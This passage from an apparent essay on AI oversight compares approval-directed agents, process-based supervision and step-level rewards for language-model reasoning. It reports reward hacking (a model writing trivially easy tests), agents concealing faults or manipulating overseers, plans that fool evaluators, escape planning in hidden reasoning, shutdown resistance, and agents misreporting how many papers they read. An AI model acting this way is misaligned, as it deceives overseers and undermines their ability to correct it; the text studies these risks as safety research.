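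Farquhar and colleagues also object to step rewards with full-horizon training, for the same reason. They say this combination teaches an agent to follow a process that looks good and also achieves a high outcome reward. In one of their experiments, a model earned step rewards for writing correct tests and learned to write very easy ones, because its own code would have to pass them later.

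## Agents that do what an overseer would approve of

Christiano's proposal of December 2014 makes approval part of how an agent decides what to do. In the essay that sets it out, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. (Arbital was a website for explaining technical ideas.) For every action it could take, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate that action if he considered it at length, and it then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts Arthur with a *goal-directed* agent, which predicts the results of each action and picks the one whose results best serve its goal. In symbols, the two rules are

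$$a_{\text{approval}} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{Hugh}}(a)\right] \qquad\qquad a_{\text{goal}} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[U(\text{outcome}) \mid a\right]$$

Here $r_{\text{Hugh}}(a)$ is Hugh's considered rating of action $a$, $U$ is a score for outcomes, $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, and $\arg\max$ gives the action with the highest expected value.

At the internet provider, a goal-directed agent built to minimize complaints predicts how many would follow from each of the four plans, and it breaks the complaints form. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each plan, so his choice depends on how long the imagined Hugh thinks. The overseer in the earlier example read short descriptions of the plans and gave the router restarts a 4 and the booklet a 7. If Hugh would give the restarts an 8 after studying the fault logs for a few hours, Arthur would choose them, even though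 the real Hugh never does that studying.

In the simplest version, Arthur can consult a system that assigns probabilities to sentences in ordinary language. He uses it to predict how Hugh would rate an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good the action is. Christiano prefers hours to much longer periods because a person who thinks for a very long time might change his priorities or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. Christiano also lets the imagined Hugh use powerful computers, many assistants and hindsight. Hindsight weakens the safety argument, since a Hugh who looked back on a month of falling complaints might well rate the new address check highly. Anyone who wants the protection of advance approval therefore has to exclude hindsight.

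### The lesser of two abilities

Christiano concedes that Arthur can be far from optimal. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh would think are good, which may be worse than the moves a good chess program would play. According to the Arbital essay, the quality of Arthur's decisions can't exceed the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because Arthur takes an action only when it looks good to both.

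That reason is too generous, because the rule doesn't require the action to look good to Arthur. If Arthur can tell that hardly anyone will read the booklet, but predicts that Hugh would still rate sending it above everything else, Arthur sends it. The lesser ability is also only an upper limit, which Arthur may not reach. For example, suppose Hugh's top-rated action is the best one 80% of the time, and Arthur correctly predicts Hugh's top-rated action 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, Arthur takes the best action about 72% of the time, plus any times it mispredicts Hugh's rating and happens to choose the best action.

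Hugh might still prefer this to doing the work himself. His ratings are only imagined, so he can oversee many agents at once, and the imagined Hugh can think about each decision for longer than would be practical in real life. Christiano also expects Arthur to help strengthen its own overseer over time.

Christiano's most ambitious suggestion is that Hugh could rate much smaller decisions. For example, he could rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than its final move. If the program makes billions of such choices and Hugh (hypothetically) thinks hard about each, the whole system could be much smarter than he is. But Christiano acknowledges that such a system may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, which weakens the protection. Advance approval kept the provider's agent away from the address check because the overseer saw no point in it.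 If the overseer instead approved a search in which the agent tries small changes on a sample of customers and keeps whatever reduces complaints, every step might seem sensible to the overseer. The search could then find the router restarts or the broken form.

### A bridge that may collapse

Arthur usually can't predict exactly what Hugh would say, so Hugh's ratings have to lead Arthur to sensible choices when it is uncertain. In Christiano's example, Arthur could drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it thinks Hugh knows whether the bridge will collapse. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, Arthur drives across. The last two rows of the table instead use invented ratings that reflect how good or bad the consequences are.

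| Ratings | Action | Bridge would hold (99%) | Bridge would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action only | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By consequences | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| By consequences | Detour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Under the best-action ratings, Hugh makes no factual mistake and Arthur predicts him as well as its information allows, but an unnecessary detour gets the same 0 as a crossing that ends in the river. When the ratings follow the consequences, the detour scores 0.999 and the crossing 0.99.

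Arthur would choose it at any rating above 0.99, but at 0.98 he would cross. Hugh therefore has to judge how bad a collapse is compared with a delay. Someone writing a goal for a goal-directed agent has to make the same kind of judgment, so people still have to think about outcomes when they use approval.

Another remedy is for Hugh to judge the action by what Arthur knows. Hugh would then rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe, and a 99% chance of it being safe might not be enough. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies, and notes that this is easier if Hugh understands what possibilities Arthur is considering.

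About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he made this a central advantage of the design. In his example, an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer can reward the right choice without finding out where the diamond is, by working out which box is more likely to contain it, using at least as much evidence and thinking for at least as long as the AI does. Rating an action requires knowing what the AI knows "and nothing more", whereas judging an entire future would require far more, including answers to open questions about what kind of society people want. Even rating an action is difficult when the AI knows much more than its overseer.

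### Leaving decisions open

Christiano next claims that approval commits designers to very little. A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal might never correct it. The designers might also build in a bad theory of decision-making, bad starting beliefs or a bad way of handling infinite quantities. Arthur's designers don't have to settle any of these choices permanently. In a situation nobody foresaw, Arthur does whatever Hugh would most approve of, and it can change its own reasoning or even its overseer if Hugh approves.

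A good test is whether an agent shuts down when told to. *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that is firmly instructed to turn off but believes it could serve its users better by staying on. A goal-directed agent with that belief might resist. An approval-directed agent shuts down if the user would rate that action most highly. The user decides whether to make exceptions, such as for emergencies in which the agent has good information.

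This flexibility also means that any good property of the agent lasts only as long as the overseer approves of it. One forum commenter used accuracy as an example. If an overseer would disapprove of the agent learning some fact, the agent has an incentive to hide the fact or act as if it didn't know it. Another commenter worried about letting Arthur change its overseer. A manipulator would only have to persuade Hugh once to hand over the ratings, and could then approve of keeping control of them. Christiano writes that such systems inherit their stability, or instability, from their overseers. So one mistaken approval, rather than a mistake in the original design, can still make a bad decision permanent.

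### Careless overseers and listless agents

The most important safety claim is that approval-directed agents fail gracefully. The Arbital essay describes a case in which Hugh is apathetic and evaluates proposed actions only superficially. Christiano expects that Arthur would become listless and that Hugh would quickly notice. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to hide the problem and work against its users. Likewise, if Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects, the only problem is that some of its intelligence is wasted. If Arthur misunderstands what Hugh likes, it will probably become useless before it becomes malicious.

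Christiano gives a fuller reason in another Arbital essay, on what he calls *act-based* agents. These include approval-directed agents, agents that imitate what a user would tell them to do, and agents that infer what the user would prefer them to do. He argues that an agent with even a very vague model of people could predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed. Many slightly wrong models would also lead an agent to ask the user what to do without manipulating the answer, and the agent could then use the answers to correct its model. He compares the good-enough behaviours to a massive crater around the right one, so designers only have to land somewhere inside it.

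He allows that the mistake might go unnoticed if apathetic Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. This exception is too narrow, because Hugh could also approve of concealment without meaning to. An apathetic overseer at the internet provider would probably rate a short report of a quiet month above a long one about unexplained faults, without wanting anyone to deceive him. Arthur would then predict a higher rating for leaving the faults out, and Hugh would never see the bad work that should have alerted him. Leaving them out takes only one action, so a short optimisation horizon wouldn't prevent it. David Lindner, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper on one-step training, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent can still have an incentive to seek high approval by bad means within a single step.

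Concealment could also result if the designers accidentally specify an overseer other than Hugh. That overseer would have reason to approve only of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the error and fix it. Christiano thinks a failed attempt to specify Hugh would rarely pick out another equally intelligent overseer. He worries more about versions in which Arthur learns from rated examples, since someone else might manage to enter ratings.

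In a comment on the crater argument on Arbital, Ryan Carey raised a problem that applies even when the right person does the rating. He accepted that actions close to what people ordinarily do might be safe, but argued that an agent that searches for the highest-rated action can end up choosing something extreme that nobody foresaw.

The number of options makes a large difference here. Suppose that one possible action in a million has a description that would fool Hugh into giving it the top rating. The chance that at least one of $n$ randomly drawn options is of this kind is

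$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

With ten options, the chance that at least one is deceptive is about 1 in 100,000. With ten million, it is over 99.99%, and Arthur's rule then gives Arthur no reason to prefer an honest action to the deceptive one. *Abstract approval-direction* concedes that if Arthur learns from real ratings, it may come to favour actions that distort the judgment of anyone who merely looks at them. Christiano reports that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

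The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the crater argument for another reason. As Christiano recounts it, Yudkowsky worried that a system for predicting people might learn that they approve of whatever maximises some measure of value. If the measure is slightly wrong, the system could predict that its users would approve of a plan that kills them. Christiano was not convinced, because any human would find that prediction comically bad. He thinks the question is how hard it would be for the system to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain.

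Christiano's argument that these agents fail gracefully is convincing for errors that arise by chance, such as a careless rating or a half-trained predictor choosing among familiar actions. It is much weaker for errors that a search selects because they raise the rating. Better search is part of what makes an agent capable, so graceful failure is least certain in the most capable agents, where it matters most.

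### Christiano's own worries

Christiano ended the Arbital essay with three worries about the design. The first was whether an approval-directed agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer. The second was whether people could define approval through examples alone, without first sharing many concepts with the machine. He was cautiously optimistic about both. The third, which he thought was probably more important, was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goals arising inside it. He guessed that this would depend on how AI developed.

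He pointed out that there is much more data about cause and effect than about what a user approves of. For small decisions, however, approval can be easier to learn. For example, he had recently written a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, and the rule performed poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice.

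In 2014 he also doubted that designers could get an approval-directed agent by searching through many possible agents and keeping those that behaved well in tests. Such a search gives no control over how the agent works inside, and an agent that earned approval in the tests might not seek it elsewhere. He later came to think that this kind of search, including the gradual adjustment that trains neural networks, could probably produce one.

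### A predictor or a reward?

A sceptic might see Arthur as a goal-directed agent whose goal is approval. *Possibility of act-based agents*, by Issa Rice, collects several versions of this doubt. If Arthur scores every action and takes the one with the highest score, it is still maximising something, which the design was supposed to avoid. It might then try to trick Hugh into giving high ratings, just as an agent trained on outcomes might tamper with its reward.

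Christiano answered this in the forum comments on his essay. An action can affect the rating in two ways: it changes which action Hugh is rating, and it may change Hugh. An agent that maximises its next reward benefits from both, whereas Arthur is supposed to care only about which action gets the better rating from the same Hugh. In his example, action X would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If Y's ordinary rating is 0.7, the ratings are:

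| | Hugh if the agent does not do X | Hugh after X |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of X | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Rating of Y | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A reward maximiser gets 0.8 for doing X and 0.7 for doing Y, so it does X. Arthur compares the two ratings within each column, and Y has the higher rating in both, so it does Y. To learn to make this comparison, Arthur needs ratings of actions it didn't take, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide.

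This protection can fail if the manipulation changes which action Hugh prefers. Say that Hugh would normally rate leaving him alone at 0.8 and manipulating him at 0.1, but after being manipulated would rate them at 0.1 and 1. Let $p$ be the probability, by Arthur's estimate, that a manipulated Hugh will supply the ratings. The expected ratings are then

$$\text{leave alone: } 0.8(1-p) + 0.1p \qquad\qquad \text{manipulate: } 0.1(1-p) + p$$

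Arthur manipulates Hugh if $p$ is above about 44%. But $p$ depends on what Arthur itself is going to do, so Arthur will manipulate Hugh if it expects to and leave him alone if it doesn't. Christiano accepted this and said he relied more on two other safeguards. Designers can make each action too small to contain a whole attack, and they can define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. This definition in effect sets $p$ to zero.

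Some defenders of the design argue that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to gain control over its reward, whereas Arthur could consult a predictor that learned from examples of Hugh's ratings. Training corrects such a predictor for guessing too high as well as too low, so it doesn't favour actions that push Hugh's ratings up. On this view, a poor predictor makes Arthur less useful but gives it no particular reason to work against Hugh.

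The distinction is real, but Arthur still favours actions that the predictor overrates, because it always takes the action with the highest predicted rating. One forum writer who had defended the predictor version later opposed approval-directed agents with a wide choice of actions, arguing that they would look for plans that fool the evaluator. A critic replied that every planning agent relies on some model to judge its plans and could exploit that model's mistakes. An objection specific to approval would need evidence that a model of approval is unusually easy to fool, which neither side measured.

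Christiano's later work made the distinction less important for his own design. In a more concrete version, the system usually carries out the action it proposes, but sometimes it sends a description of the action to a human operator instead. The operator scores the description from −1 to 1, with help from other AI systems, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The operator still judges actions in advance, but training now selects the agent directly for earning high scores.

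Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, tries to defend the idea without relying on the training methods that Christiano built around it, which Byrnes doesn't expect to work very well. He draws on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. An agent that maximises a human's future evaluation has reason to brainwash that human. If the human instead evaluates the plan beforehand, brainwashing gets a low score because it hasn't yet changed his mind.

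Byrnes thinks that people sometimes work this way. In his example, a man called Alex admires someone honest and would love that person's approval. Alex could win it by deception, but the plan repels him as soon as he imagines what his hero would think of it. The analogy is some evidence that this kind of motive is compatible with general intelligence. It is weaker evidence that the motive is reliable, and Byrnes grants that Alex might go ahead anyway if other considerations outweighed it.

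He also describes two obstacles to building such an AI. No human could inspect the billions or trillions of plans it would consider, so it would need a learned model of the overseer, whose judgments might diverge from the real person's. Even an accurate model would be limited by what the overseer knows. If the AI were inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considered exploring a phenomenon its overseer had never heard of, the model couldn't judge whether the idea was good. Byrnes writes that he doesn't know whether either problem has a solution.

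## Systems built from steps that people understand

An overseer who can't judge a whole plan may still be able to judge a small piece of it. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought proposed breaking a long task into short subtasks that each make sense on their own, an approach known as *factored cognition*. People demonstrate each subtask or rate attempts at it, and these demonstrations and ratings are used to train the part of the system that does it. The result is a *process-based system*. A designer or the system can choose the subtasks, since dividing up a task is itself a subtask.

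People already trust some conclusions because of how they reached them. For example, archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools from the surrounding sediment, where iron-bearing minerals preserve a record of the Earth's magnetic polarity. They have no known age to check the estimate against, but they understand every step that led to it.

### The literature review and the business adviser

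Stuhlmüller and Byun illustrate the idea with someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them:

1. Clarify the question, including which supplements, which benefits and how the answer will affect the decision.
2. Search for papers that might answer it.
3. Check whether each study addresses the question in similar people, whether it is a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
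4. Throw out any study that fails one of these checks.
5. Combine the remaining studies into an answer that explains the evidence.
6. If no studies remain, relax the question and search again.

They admit that this process is far from great, but people can supervise each step without knowing whether iron works. For instance, researchers could label a set of papers by hand to train the part that recognises randomised trials. If developers instead trained all the parts together on how much users liked the final answer, that part might learn to label weak studies as randomised trials when users would like their conclusions. A reader who checked only the labels would not notice the error.

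The second example is an adviser on business decisions. The outcome-based version is a neural network like MuZero, trained on trades, product launches and hires to maximise profit or some other long-term measure. The process-based version imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. A mixed version does the same, but when several decisions look similarly good, it uses a black-box predictor of long-term results to choose between them.

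The internet provider could use the mixed version. Suppose the overseer shortlists every plan whose advance estimate reaches some minimum, and an accurate predictor picks the shortlisted plan that will reduce complaints most:

| Minimum estimate | Shortlist | Choice | Measured result | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | D | D: booklet | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | A, D | A: staffing | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | A, B, D | B: router restarts | 10 | 10 |
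| 1 | A, B, C, D | C: broken form | 12 | −20 |

With a minimum of 4, the mixed adviser finds the best plan, which neither pure version does. But the company can't see the last column. It sees only that complaints fall further each time it lowers the minimum, so if it adjusts the minimum to reduce the complaint count, it ends up with the broken form.

### Tasks with no results to measure

Stuhlmüller and Byun first argue that training AI on steps people understand could make it more useful for long-term planning. Developers can quickly measure whether a video keeps people watching or a short conversation persuades someone, but they can't wait decades to learn the effects of a vaccine before training a system to forecast them. They have similar trouble with government policy and AI safety research. Ought therefore worries that outcome training will make AI much better at persuasion than at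 long-term planning. If people can break planning into short steps, they can train a system on those steps without waiting to see how the plans turn out.

Stuhlmüller gave a more everyday example in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. If someone asks whether any published paper refutes a claim and the answer is no, the answer itself contains nothing to check. The only good reason to believe it is that the search would have found such a paper if one existed.

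People could train a system for such tasks this way, but good steps don't guarantee a good answer. If a forecast needs 20 judgments in a row, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is $0.95^{20}$, about 36%. Errors matter less in a literature review, where one misjudged study out of fifty may not change the conclusion. For a thirty-year forecast, nobody can find out how well the whole procedure works without the same results that were unavailable for training.

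Some tasks may also be hard to break into steps. In the same interview, Stuhlmüller said AI models were surprisingly useless to him for planning his company's strategy, even with access to his email and messages, and he blamed this on how hard such work is to check. His experience supports his view of what outcome training is bad at. But he also thought it would be much harder to reduce company strategy entirely to formally verifiable parts than to check some of its properties, such as whether its claims are consistent.

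### No final score to game

The second argument is that process-based systems are safer. Ought expects that as systems trained on outcomes become more capable, they will compromise sensors or corrupt institutions whenever that is the easier way to get a high score. In a process-based system, the part that recognises randomised trials gets credit for recognising them correctly but none for the reader's final decision, so it has no incentive to steer that decision.

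This argument is strong against schemes that need several parts to work together, but weaker within a single part, because any part that learns from human ratings can still learn to please the raters. For example, the part that writes the final summary could learn to make it more convincing without making it more accurate. Other parts can limit the damage by checking the summary against the studies, if people trained them to do that rather than agree with it. Stuhlmüller and Byun call their approach "safety by construction", but they claim only that it may avoid catastrophe if people understand every part's role and have good arguments that each part will fulfil it.

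### Which kind of system would spread

Stuhlmüller and Byun also claim that both kinds of system are *attractors*, meaning that developers who settle on one kind tend to stay with it. Teams with a process-based system are drawn towards outcomes because they can almost always improve their score on any one measure by training all the parts together. The parts then lose their separate meanings, so people can no longer interpret them one at a time.

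The pull towards process depends on the system checking proposed changes to itself. For example, one part might propose changing some of the system's internal settings to improve the results, and another might reject the proposal because the parts would no longer have clear roles. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that this pull is much weaker, since it works only within individual systems and assumes a fairly sharp distinction between parts with clear roles and parts without them.

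A forum commenter on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* asked why a system's maintainers would give it such a rule when they would be under strong pressure to optimise for results. I think the objection is right, because the reviewing part protects clear roles only if somebody has already decided that clear roles matter more than the score.

The commenter suggested that economics would do more to encourage process-based systems. A company that builds robotic arms can buy a general-purpose vision network and share the cost of training it with many other users, which is cheaper than training one network for the whole job. This gives companies a reason to build systems from separate parts, but not to train those parts on human judgments. The vision network, for example, could be trained on outcomes.

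Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that the history of machine learning favours outcome training, and wrote that OpenAI and DeepMind had better infrastructure for it than for collecting feedback on process. They hoped that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, which would require someone to have worked out how to build good ones by then.

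### Hidden thinking between the visible steps

Steven Byrnes initially couldn't see how process-based supervision would make an AI safe. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), he imagines asking an AI to design a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. The AI thinks for a while before printing each step of its work. Each printed step is the outcome of thinking that nobody can see, so Byrnes says that calling the steps a process people can supervise is "almost a shell game". The AI could use its first stretch of thinking to plan an escape onto the internet, then print whatever would help that plan.

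Ought's version addresses this problem by keeping each stretch of hidden thinking short. Stuhlmüller and Byun want to limit both the computation that nobody can interpret and the uninterpretable information that passes between steps. They think a model is most likely to develop dangerous aims of its own when it can hide extensive knowledge from people, comparable to whole new branches of science. A small model that reads one paper and reports whether it describes a randomised trial has little capacity to hide that much knowledge.

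Byrnes suspected that Ought had something like this in mind, and he was open to the argument that a language model can't form and carry out a dangerous plan while computing a single character of text. But he doubted that a system with such tight limits could do much useful work. He also couldn't say how much hidden thinking is too much, though he considered an hour of brainstorming with a large scratchpad far more worrying than a single pass through GPT-4. Karnofsky's version, by contrast, lets the AI think out of sight for hours, as long as it has no internet access or contact with people during that time.

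The limit on hidden thinking makes each step safer. But the main weakness of Ought's answer, which Byrnes identified, is that the system is useful only if many small steps can together do what one long stretch of thinking does. Neither Byrnes nor Stuhlmüller and Byun tested whether they can.

Another commenter on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* doubted that complex process-based systems are easier to understand. This commenter expected that knowing a system's training environment and the outcome it was trained for would let them predict its failures better than those of an equally good program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Searching automatically for inputs that make the trained system fail is probably easier too. People might therefore do more good by spending their limited time specifying the outcome better.

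For software with thorough tests, that may well be the better use of their time. It doesn't help with the vaccine forecast, where the outcome arrives decades too late even if it is specified perfectly. The prediction also depends on the agent pursuing the intended outcome in ways people can anticipate, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not do.

### What became of the approach in Elicit

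Ought built a research assistant called Elicit, which Stuhlmüller and Byun now run as a company. In October 2023, the company said it had built the tool using process supervision and was betting that process-based systems would become dominant.

In February 2025, Elicit launched automated reports that follow the literature-review procedure by searching for papers, screening them and extracting data. Users can inspect and edit every intermediate step. A May 2026 version of its systematic review tool handles up to 40,000 papers and records a reason and a supporting quotation for every screening decision. By Elicit's own figures, the tool keeps 97% of the relevant papers and rejects 93% of the irrelevant ones when screening abstracts, compared with 98% and 69% for pairs of human reviewers. According to UBC Wiki's summary of an independent 2025 case study, Bernard and colleagues compared an earlier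 version with one existing review and found the tool a useful complement to human work, to be used with caution.

Elicit's training has changed more than its procedure. Elicit now gives much of the work to general-purpose models from other companies, though it still tests them on individual steps. Elicit's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5*, for example, found that Anthropic's model extracted data from papers with 96.5% accuracy, against 89.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that all these models are trained on outcomes, and that Elicit does only a little training of its own, mostly to make large jobs efficient. Elicit has therefore largely given up its 2022 plan to train each part of the system on human demonstrations and feedback.

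Stuhlmüller thinks outcome training still causes the problem that Ought set out to solve. He described an informal test in which his team told several AI agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. The finished report didn't reveal that the general-purpose agents hadn't analysed all 100 papers, but they admitted it when the team asked how many they had read.

Elicit's solution is to have its agent write a program first. The program might call other AI models to screen every paper and then extract data from each one that passes, and ordinary software runs it exactly as written. Elicit launched this agent in December 2025, after rebuilding much of its system to make it more flexible (Elicit, 2025). Byun says that paper number 9,999 goes through the same process as paper number 5. This guarantees that no paper gets skipped, but the model reading a paper may still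 misjudge it.

The record of what an agent opened also helps against Byrnes's shell game. In Stuhlmüller's example, a model summarises a paper's conclusions without opening the methods section. Anyone reading the record can see this regardless of how the model describes its reasoning, but they can't see what the model does with the sections it has read.

In August 2026, Elicit extended the agent to high-stakes decisions about drug development, which makes it similar to the process-based business adviser. It also released *BioDecisionBench*, a benchmark of 40 tasks based on 26 cases of faulty reasoning in the life sciences. Elicit's agent raised 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5. This is modest evidence that the approach helps, because Elicit designed both the agent and the test, and because raising a consideration is easier than weighing it well.

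None of this tests whether process supervision prevents reward hacking in training. Stuhlmüller points out that a check used as a training reward has to withstand a model that optimises hard against it, whereas a check on a finished model can be useful even if it misses things. Elicit mostly checks finished models, and he considers it an open question whether it is better to check the process or the output.

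Under Ought's definitions, Elicit is now partly process-based and partly outcome-based, because its parts have clear roles but outcome training shaped the models that fill them. The limit on hidden thinking has also loosened. Reading one paper may still take little computation, but the agent that plans the work is a powerful model that thinks at length before it writes the program. Byrnes's objection therefore applies most strongly to the planning step, which determines all the others. People can read the program before trusting its results, but their safety then depends on how well they judge a finished proposal instead of on how little thinking went into it.

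## Rewarding the reasoning steps of language models

Before answering, a language model can write a *chain of thought*, a text that works through the problem. Developers can reward each step of this text instead of only the final answer. Researchers first compared the two kinds of reward in mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer and people can grade the steps.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

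In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a task in ordinary language. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. In the most outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples and then wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and training reinforced the ones that ended in the right number. In the most process-based version, the model learned to imitate about 7,000 solutions written by people.

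Some versions also had a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions. An answer-trained reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, while a step-trained one learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong final answer, and reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems where the solution contained a wrong step.

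| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Answer-trained judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Answer-trained judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step-trained judge | 14.1% | 3.5% |
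| Imitation, then reward from an answer-trained judge | Answer-trained judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from a step-trained judge | Step-trained judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without a judge, the two methods produced nearly the same number of correct answers, but the model rewarded for answers reached correct ones through bad reasoning more often. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the correct answer, 12.

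The reasoning error rates are noisy because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to report a mistake and 31.7% if only one did, and the 11.4% would likewise be 4.8% or 18.0%. It is plausible that the second rate is lower than the first, but how much lower is uncertain.

The answer-trained judge did surprisingly well. Uesato and colleagues used its scores, instead of answer checks, to reward the model that had seen only five worked examples, and that model's reasoning error was only 5.5%. Although the judge had learned only from final answers, it agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right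 answer. In the internet provider example, by contrast, breaking the complaints form leads directly to the result the company measures.

The last row of the table is the closest to myopic training. Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode: the model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one the step-trained judge rated highest, and continued from it. The result was within half a percentage point of the version that rewarded whole solutions, so optimising one step at a time barely reduced performance in school arithmetic. Outcomes still influenced the judge, though. It started as a copy of the answer-trained judge, and the people who labelled steps for its training could see a correct solution.

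### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made a similar comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. The solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one, and produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly gave the labellers solutions that the current judge rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, to avoid spending labelling time on obvious errors.

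The step-trained judge estimates the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is correct. The score of a solution with $n$ steps is the probability that all of them are correct, which the researchers calculate as

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the judge trained on reasoning steps picked the solution it scored highest. Its choices had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. A judge trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote, although it had learned from about ten times as many solutions. The step-trained judge's lead was larger when there were more solutions to choose from.

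On the easiest problems, the answer-trained judge became slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, because they included more wrong solutions that it rated highly. The step-trained judge did not get worse on the same solutions. On 234 recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it picked a right answer from 100 attempts 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained judge.

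The two judges had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They trained each small judge on the same solutions and used the large step-trained judge in place of human labellers. Step labels still worked better than whole-solution labels, whether those came from the large judge or from checking final answers. This is good evidence that a judge learns more when its labels show where a mistake occurred. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found no difference in final answers because the earlier study had far fewer step labels.

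OpenAI announced that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because Lightman and colleagues used the judge only to choose among finished solutions and never trained GPT-4 on its scores. Choosing among 1,860 attempts can favour ones that the judge overrates, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the attempts themselves in whatever direction scores well. The labellers also knew each problem's correct final answer, so their ratings weren't advance approval in the strict sense.

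### Step labels made from final answers

Human labels are expensive, and researchers soon found a way to do without them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one that has the potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they have a language model continue the solution from that point $N$ times, and they compare the resulting answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the correct answer $a^*$. The label can be the share of continuations that succeed:

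$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of continuations with } a_j = a^*}{N}$$

A cruder version gives the step a 1 if any continuation succeeds and a 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations. If three succeed, the step gets 0.375 from the first method and 1 from the cruder one. They trained their judge on the cruder labels because these are simpler to use.

The labels made training more effective. Rewards from this judge raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder problems. With rewards from a judge trained on answers, accuracy rose to only 81.8% and 31.3%, respectively.

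But such a label doesn't show whether the step is right. The statement that there are two days in a day would probably get full marks, because continuations from it would still arrive at 12 masks. A correct but difficult step might get a 0 because the model that writes the continuations isn't good enough to finish the problem. The soft label estimates the value function from the corridor example, which is the expected return from continuing in a particular way. If the internet provider labelled its agent's steps by simulating what follows from each, the new address check would get a high label, since complaints almost always fall after it.

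Rewards of this kind give the agent credit earlier, but they still reward it for the outcome. Because no overseer judges the steps, they don't support the claim that approval keeps an agent from using means whose purpose its overseer can't see.

Other methods combine judgments of the step with outcomes. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds a discounted bonus to a rating of the step itself if the completed solution is correct. Human labels can also mix the two, since Uesato and colleagues point out that someone who marks intermediate steps may be judging the steps or deferring to the outcome. Anyone assessing the safety of a step reward therefore has to find out what its labels are based on.

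### The return to final answers

The models that later became known for long chains of thought learned mostly from rewards for their final answers. In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues) called this the conventional approach to reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning. The best-documented case is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained two models.

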